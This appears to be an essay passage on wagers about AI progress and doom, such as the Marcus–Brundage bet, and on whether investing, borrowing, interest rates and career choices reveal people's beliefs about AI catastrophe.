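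- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer.
- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting proofs for a computer to check.

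Marcus and Brundage negotiated the terms of their bet. They left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They agreed that a task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Judges acceptable to both will decide. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries. The AI must correctly convert all 20 papers in a test set.

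If AI does the first six tasks and also converts proofs, Brundage still needs an eighth to win. It must be a book, a screenplay or a discovery that could compete for one of the world's most prestigious prizes. One reader thought those three tasks went beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

Around the start of 2026, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. He is an interested party, but Taylor agreed that no system had managed four and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading test. In September 2026 Marcus still listed avoiding invented facts and writing prize-worthy novels among the things machines struggle with. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year check on AI progress, offers some indirect evidence. One of its tests requires AI to turn a one-paragraph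 prompt into ten hours of a text adventure as good as an admired existing game. Two AI models the forecaster consulted both answered that AI clearly couldn't do this yet.

Alpöge's announcement may give Brundage's side its best candidate for the eighth task. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery. They would also have to find out how much Alpöge contributed, since the terms allow little or no human involvement.

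In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. By mid-November 2025, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put his chance at 14.5 percent. Both forecasts predate the advances of 2026.

### What the odds reveal

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is

20,000/22,000 ≈ 91 percent.

If Metaculus's probability of 14.5 percent were right, Brundage would lose about $16,800 on average. He evidently thought the probability was much higher. In 2025 he predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, though he called this very rough.

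Both men also pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage was going to give $20,000 to charity anyway, and thinks Marcus's favorite charity does half as much good per dollar as his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and winning would gain him $1,000. The break-even probability would still be 91 percent, but he would have less than $20,000 at stake. If he liked Marcus's charity as much as his own, only his reputation would be at stake.

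Marcus breaks even if there is just a 9 percent chance that AI will fall short. He and Brundage later added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part, apparently because some readers had concluded that Marcus was unsure. The note is right, because Marcus's acceptance shows only that his credence is above 9 percent, and someone who was 99 percent sure would have taken the same odds.

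The odds would be evidence against Marcus only if he had refused less generous ones, as Richard Lindzen reportedly did in the dispute over global warming. But in 2022 Marcus seems to have offered Musk an even bet, on much easier tests and with two more years for AI to pass them.

### Stakes that are trivial to a rich man

Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that half a million dollars was "chump change" for Musk, though it was real money to them. If Musk was worth $200 billion, $500,000 was the same share of his wealth as 25 cents is for someone with $100,000. On the same scale, Marcus's $1 million was equivalent to 50 cents and Hankejh's $10 million to $5. Few people would take the time to read a contract for amounts that small, even if they were sure of winning.

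Accepting would have been just as uninformative, since publicity alone could be worth 50 cents to him. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch's bet about the AI market argued more generally that a bettor's seriousness is shown by the bet's size relative to their income and resources, rather than by the raw sum.

For someone as rich as Musk, only reputation is a large enough stake, and Marcus couldn't easily have changed that by raising the bet. To make Musk risk even 1 percent of a $200 billion fortune on an even bet, Marcus and his backers would have needed to put up $2 billion. If they had asked Musk to risk $2 billion against their $1 million, he would have needed a 99.95 percent chance of winning just to break even, so declining would have been consistent with almost any opinion.

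### Losing in public

However, the two sides do not risk their reputations equally. Marcus gained attention from the 2022 offer even though Musk ignored it. His newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours, a conference offered to host a debate, and Fortune published his article. He also took little risk. If in 2024 there was a 7 percent chance that Musk would accept and a 5 percent chance that Marcus would then lose, the chance that Marcus would have to pay was about one in 300.

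A challenger can want attention and still be sincere. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer says openly that he is proposing a bet because nothing else gets people to take skepticism about AI seriously. But a large sum shouldn't impress onlookers much when the other person will almost certainly ignore the offer.

A well-known person who is challenged to a bet can lose much more than the stake. For example, a famous economist who is 70 percent sure of a forecast would expect to gain $400 from an even $1,000 bet, counting only the money. But if people would quote her defeat for years, she might be willing to pay $5,000 to avoid that, while valuing the credit for winning at only $1,000. She would then be risking the equivalent of $6,000 to gain $2,000, and would have to be 75 percent sure just to break even. She should therefore decline the bet, even though she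 thinks she would probably win.

This excuse is weaker when the forecast is already public. Musk never bet on his 2024 prediction, but Marcus still quoted it at length in September 2026. Declining protected Musk only from whatever extra embarrassment comes with losing a bet. He also made similar predictions in 2025 and 2026, which suggests he doesn't worry much about being wrong in public.

The asymmetry is much harder on people who warn of unlikely events. Suppose an engineer says there is a 10 percent chance that an AI failure will black out a major city this year, and suppose she is exactly right about the risk. She bets $100 against $1,200 and expects to gain

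0.1 × 1,200 − 0.9 × 100 = 30 dollars.

She will still lose nine times out of ten, and more often if the city fixes the fault because of her warning.

If she makes ten such bets on unrelated risks, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, there is a 35 percent chance that she loses all ten. A skeptic who put each risk at 1 percent would have given that result a 90 percent chance. Ten straight losses therefore favor the skeptic's estimate by a factor of only about 2.6, but a headline about her losing all ten bets would make her look like a crank. She can reasonably refuse to bet if she expects people to remember the result and forget the odds. Musk and Brundage can't use this excuse, because each said his prediction would probably come true.

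### Too many challenges

Famous people also receive more challenges than they can consider. In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado joined the argument between Tyler Cowen and his colleagues over whether intellectuals should bet. He wrote that strangers frequently bombarded him with belligerent or offbeat challenges to his claims. Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, and Dourado imagined that Cowen found such challenges exhausting.

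Someone who gets 300 challenges a year and takes 20 minutes to judge whether each is fair would need 100 hours for that alone, before any negotiation, which took Christiano and Yudkowsky months. Such a person has to ignore most challenges whatever they believe, so their silence about any one is very weak evidence of their views. Dourado still thought onlookers can learn something from a refusal to bet, because the prospect of winning should often outweigh the drawbacks. But like Cowen, he worried that a betting norm would discourage unconventional ideas.

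Once a challenge is public, other people can add to the burden on the person challenged. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about AI. Alexander writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that podcasters and debating societies filled his inbox with offers to host the debate and promised to contact Pinker too. He apologized to Pinker for unintentionally harassing him. Pinker declined to debate because he finds debates confrontational, but he published his arguments and invited Alexander to answer them.

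### Asking for a number

Pinker's reply shows that a person can decline a challenge without avoiding the question. Someone offered a bad bet can state a probability or propose different terms instead. It is fair to ask anyone who makes confident public forecasts for one or the other, even if they are too rich, busy or famous to take the bet. Stating a probability takes a minute and doesn't require them to trust the challenger to pay.

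Musk had good reasons to ignore Marcus's offer to bet in 2024. If he thought the terms were unfair, he could have defined "smarter than any one human" or offered to be judged on most tasks instead of every task. Brundage's bet with Marcus set the threshold at eight out of ten tasks, none of which required robots. If Musk had given his prediction a 60 percent probability, listeners could have scored it at the end of 2025 and compared that probability with the one he gave for 2026.

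Musk's silence is only weak evidence of insincerity, because he may ignore nearly everyone who demands something from him. It is a better reason to give his predicted dates little weight. He has named a new date almost every year since 2024 without giving a probability for any of them, though he could easily have included one in the August 31 post.

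## Investment and borrowing as implicit bets on AI catastrophe

Musk could avoid a bet by ignoring Marcus, but everyone has to decide how much to save, what to invest in and whether to borrow. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can make these decisions differently from other people without finding an opponent or agreeing on terms. Critics have therefore asked why AI pessimists handle their money in such ordinary ways.

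Tyler Cowen, who once called portfolios people's real bets, asks why AI pessimists aren't shorting the market. An investor shorts a share by borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen lists ten replies he has heard from effective altruists, such as "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and calls them "first-order wrong." He is puzzled that people who master so many other subjects never learn enough finance to find a workable trade. According to a column on Advisor Perspectives (2023), market prices don't reflect the risk of doom, and a pessimist could also go "long on volatility" by owning contracts that gain value when prices swing more widely.

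When Bryan Caplan announced his 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn, he added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He wrote that "if doomers took their pessimistic view seriously, they obviously would so borrow."

The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor at a festival who gave humanity a 99 percent chance of extinction within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education, and the professor dodged the questions. Bloom admitted that it was none of his business, but he suspected that the forecast had no effect on how the professor lived.

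### A crash before the catastrophe

Cowen argues, in response to people who say they won't need money, that share prices would fall once investors realized doom might be coming, possibly well before it arrived. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a set price until a set date. He wants pessimists to buy puts whose set price is far below today's market price, because these are cheap and pay only in a crash. If no crash comes, they can think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy.

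Suppose an index fund costs $100, and a put that lets its owner sell at $70 within the next year costs $1. If the fund falls to $40, the put pays $30, so $5,000 worth of puts would pay $150,000. Suppose also that ordinary crashes make the put worth 60 cents on average, and the other 40 cents is the seller's profit. A pessimist breaks even if she thinks there is an additional chance of

0.40/30 ≈ 1.3 percent

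that fear of AI will send the fund to $40 that year. If half of those crashes would come too late for her to use the money, she needs about 2.7 percent.

Many pessimists with short timelines would claim a risk higher than that. But the figure is the chance of a panic that investors have time to react to, and some pessimists don't expect one. In the future that Yudkowsky described to Christiano as most likely, the economy grows normally until everyone dies within seconds, so the puts never pay. A pessimist who expects a panic around 2041 and starts buying now will spend $75,000 over 15 years and lose $30,000 of it on average while she waits.

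Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, was at first unconvinced by such excuses. Prices depend on what investors think, so a pessimist who sees no way to profit must believe both that she is right and that she can't persuade other investors until it is too late. That is awkward for a campaigner who expects to convince the public within two years that AI companies must stop, because she should also expect those companies' shares to fall while money is still useful. By the end of his post, though, Krishnan came to think that there is very little to bet on for people who can foresee neither when the catastrophe will come nor what will lead up to it. A bank might design a contract that pays out if AI causes a collapse, but only for a customer with a few million dollars.

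Shorting shares is more dangerous than buying puts because the possible loss has no limit. Suppose a pessimist shorts 100 shares at $100 each, and an AI boom takes them to $250 before they collapse to $20. She would make $8,000 if she could hold on until the collapse, but at the peak she is $15,000 behind. If she can't deposit enough to cover the loss, her broker will close the position, and she will lose $15,000 despite being right about the collapse. Cowen seems to agree about the danger. In 2024 he asked why pessimists weren't short the market, but in the 2026 post he says he is close to the view that an investor should never be net short on an asset. He now wants them to buy puts and keep the rest of their money in shares.

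### Owning shares in AI companies

Cowen's 2026 post was a reply to the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Chivers thought shorting would be a terrible idea if the boom came and pointless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, and some recommend call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises sharply. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

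Cowen won't accept such investments as evidence, because shares usually earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. He writes that people's short positions "reveal your true soul." He is right that owning Nvidia doesn't show that someone fears extinction, but a person who owns Nvidia and no puts may still fear it.

Suppose Carla gives AI a 5 percent chance of killing everyone without warning, a 90 percent chance of causing a boom and a 5 percent chance of changing little. Dev puts the same outcomes at 60, 38 and 2 percent. Neither can spend anything after extinction, so only the other two outcomes matter when they choose investments. Carla thinks a boom is 18 times as likely as little change, and Dev thinks it is 19 times as likely. They should therefore own almost the same mix of shares and bonds, although Dev thinks extinction is twelve times as likely as Carla does.

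Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a general version of this result. In their model, the price of a risky asset relative to a safe one depends only on what investors expect if the world has not ended. So when a pessimist expects no warning, her choice between shares and bonds can't reveal her p(doom), but her total saving should reflect it.

### Extinction and interest rates

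If many people expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow and colleagues use this to estimate what investors expect from AI. In a simplified form, the real interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + δ + σg.

Here ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending a year from now), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth rate, and σ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Expected growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer soon have less reason to save.

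Suppose impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and σ is 1. The real rate is then 3 percent. If everyone comes to believe that there is a 3 percent chance of extinction each year, it rises to about 6 percent. A lender who used to want $103 back next year for every $100 now has only a 97 percent chance of being alive to collect it, so she asks for 103/0.97, or about $106. A 3 percent yearly risk may sound small, but over 30 years it comes to

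1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60 percent.

Actual rates were much lower. At the end of 2022, the United States was paying 1.6 percent above inflation on 30-year bonds, up from below zero in March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond at 2.4 percent below inflation, so its buyers agreed to lose about 70 percent of their purchasing power by the time it was repaid. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors are badly mistaken. If investors are mistaken, people who know better can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. They thought the data counted most clearly against transformative AI arriving within ten years, and they offered their argument as one model among several.

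Interest rates are useful because expecting either a boom or extinction would push them up, while the two have opposite effects on the value of shares. But many other things move interest rates too. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared rates with growth forecasts, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth never explained more than 10 percent of the changes in rates, though.

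The evidence about shared danger is worse. The original forum post cites research finding that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. The 2023 paper says most of the Cold War research found that they saved more, although it mentions a 19-country comparison that suggests the opposite.

Other economists doubt that even a boom would necessarily raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves allow that if AI kept producing new things worth buying, people might value extra money as much as ever and keep saving, in which case rates wouldn't rise. Rates would still rise if people expected extinction.

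In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI lowers interest rates. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If AI had this effect while fear of extinction pushed rates up, the two could partly cancel out and leave rates looking normal.

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and were still lower three weeks later. In their model, an average release led investors either to lower their growth forecasts or to cut the yearly probability they gave to extreme outcomes by about 0.2 percentage points. These outcomes include extinction and the end of scarcity, because money would be useless after either. It's therefore impossible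 to tell from bond prices which one investors have in mind.

Fear of extinction probably doesn't explain much of the fall in bond yields after AI releases. If the falls after all 15 releases had lasted, they would add up to about 3 percentage points. For that to happen, investors at the start of 2023 must have believed that extinction or the end of scarcity had at least a 3 percent chance of happening each year, and rates at the end of 2022 were too low for that. Andrews and Farboodi also can't rule out that something other than AI moved bond prices around those dates.

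Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range, and far below what he would expect if investors agreed with people in San Francisco about how soon AI will transform the economy. He thought central banks' efforts to control inflation explained much of the increase, and that technology companies' borrowing to build data centers was probably adding to it.

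His explanation is plausible, but these rates could also be consistent with quite a lot of pessimism. If fear of extinction caused the whole rise from 1.6 to 2.75 percent, the implied yearly risk would be 1.15 percent, or about a 29 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. Interest rates often change by a percentage point for ordinary reasons, so we can't use them to tell whether investors' average p(doom) is 2 percent or 25 percent. They are much better evidence about very short timelines, because in 2024 investors as worried as Colbourn would have wanted a return of about 20 percent a year, which nobody was paying.

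Cowen calls it embarrassing for pessimists, who often admire prediction markets, that market prices don't support their view. That gives someone like Colbourn at least a reason to wonder what he knows that investors don't. But the prices are only evidence about whether he is right, since a person can sincerely disagree with the bond market.

### Borrowing and saving with a 60 percent p(doom)

A pessimist who thinks interest rates ignore the danger should find loans cheap, as the comparison between bank loans and prepaid bets showed, so Caplan is right that pessimism is a reason to borrow. Bloom's question resembles this argument but differs from it, because a person who gives doom a 60 percent chance still sees a 40 percent chance of growing old.

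Suppose a 35-year-old can either spend $10,000 now or invest it for 30 years at 5 percent above inflation, which would give her about $43,200. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. On average she can expect

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 43,200 ≈ 17,300 dollars

from investing, which is more than the $10,000 she gives up. At a 2 percent return, the average would be only about $7,200. Even then she shouldn't stop saving altogether, because her first few thousand dollars in retirement would matter more to her than a few thousand extra now.

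To see how much she should save, suppose she has $100,000 to spend over two periods, one before and one after the date when she will know whether humanity has survived. Ignore interest, and suppose that each doubling of her spending in a period makes her equally better off. If she were certain to survive, she would spend $50,000 in each period. With a 40 percent chance of survival, she should spend

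100,000/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 71,400 dollars

in the first and leave $28,600 for the second. If she is about to retire and already has all the money, she should save $28,600. If she will earn half of it later, she should borrow $21,400. The same pessimist could therefore disappoint Bloom by saving or satisfy Caplan by borrowing, depending on when her income arrives.

The calculation leaves the professor who was 99 percent sure of extinction only about $1,000 for the second period. Bloom's question to him was fair, though we don't know the answer. People do seem to act on beliefs about their own deaths. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely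 to finish college. If a large group claimed to be 99 percent sure of extinction but saved just as much as their neighbors, it would be reasonable to doubt many of them.

Borrowing heavily is harder than Caplan suggests, since banks may turn a pessimist down, as they did Colbourn. A pessimist who does get a loan will have to live with the debt if she is wrong. If she borrows $100,000 for ten years at 3 percent above inflation and spends it on travel, she will owe about $134,000 in today's money in the 40 percent of cases where she survives. She may reasonably decide that the travel isn't worth that risk.

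Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing the catastrophe than on enjoying the time before it, and Chow and colleagues suggested borrowing to fund AI safety. A pessimist who thinks such work is useful and has good credit, but has never considered a loan, should be able to explain why. She might dislike debt, like many people who have never thought about AI.

### Why a direct bet can tell more

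Caplan has long defended bets against Cowen's view that portfolios are what count. In a post on Econlib (2021), he imagined predicting that unemployment would fall to 4 percent by January 2022. Cowen might reply that anyone who believed this should put everything into the stock market. But other investors may expect the same fall, in which case share prices already reflect it and buying shares brings no special profit. Caplan could still make money by betting against someone who disagreed with him about unemployment, because he would need to be right only about that and wouldn't have to understand everything else that affects share prices.

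One reader answered that if the market already agrees with Caplan, he has no special insight and is only good at finding "a sucker". That may be true, but Caplan's willingness to bet would still show what he thinks, even if he knows no more than other people.

Pessimists can use only part of Caplan's defense. Those who expect an AI boom can hold an ordinary index fund without contradicting themselves, because other investors may well expect one too. But Cowen would point out that investors don't seem to expect a catastrophe, so a pessimist who foresees a panic should think put options are too cheap.

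Caplan's other argument helps pessimists more. He wrote on Econlib in 2009 that portfolios are bets on "a narrow range of tightly bundled questions." An index fund, for example, is a bet on economic policy and the strength of the economy, but only as they affect share prices. Puts have the same problem. They also pay out after a banking crisis or a war, so an onlooker can't tell whether a pessimist who buys them fears AI or one of those. Caplan thought it fair to ask about the portfolios of people who make claims about financial markets. By that rule, Cowen can reasonably ask what a pessimist owns if she has predicted a crash, but not if she has predicted only extinction.

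She can buy a put today without persuading a skeptic to bet against her, and she doesn't have to rely on one person's promise to pay, as she would with a personal bet. But a put is a less direct bet on extinction than a prepaid bet.

### Careers and donations

Most people's largest investment is their working life. Suppose an engineer turns down a $400,000-a-year job and spends four years earning $150,000 a year at an AI safety nonprofit. She gives up $1 million, which is 10,000 times the $100 that Yudkowsky received from Caplan. Someone who was only pretending to worry would be very unlikely to do that, so her career is much better evidence of sincerity than a small bet or a few put options.

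A person's decision to take a job reducing the risk of extinction from AI is poor evidence of her p(doom). If she thinks her work could slightly reduce that risk, a 5 percent chance of extinction may be enough to make her take the job, because so many lives are at stake. Someone who is certain of doom has no reason to take it. Others can infer from her choice that she thinks the danger is real and that people can do something about it, but she would choose much the same whether she put the probability at 5 percent or 60.

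The inference is weaker still when the job pays well. Some of the worried people Yglesias knows advised him to work at Anthropic for the stock, and he admits that this would have paid off. Halperin told the Mercatus Center about people in San Francisco who are staking their careers and tens of billions of dollars on another industrial revolution. They evidently believe that AI will be powerful, but someone who fears it could take the same job as someone who expects only good from it. An onlooker would therefore learn more from seeing someone leave such a job.

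Donations are easier to interpret because the donor gets no salary in return, but a donor may no longer hold the belief that motivated an old donation. Most of Vasco Grilo's past donations had supported AI safety, yet by the time he bet against Colbourn he thought extinction was almost impossible.
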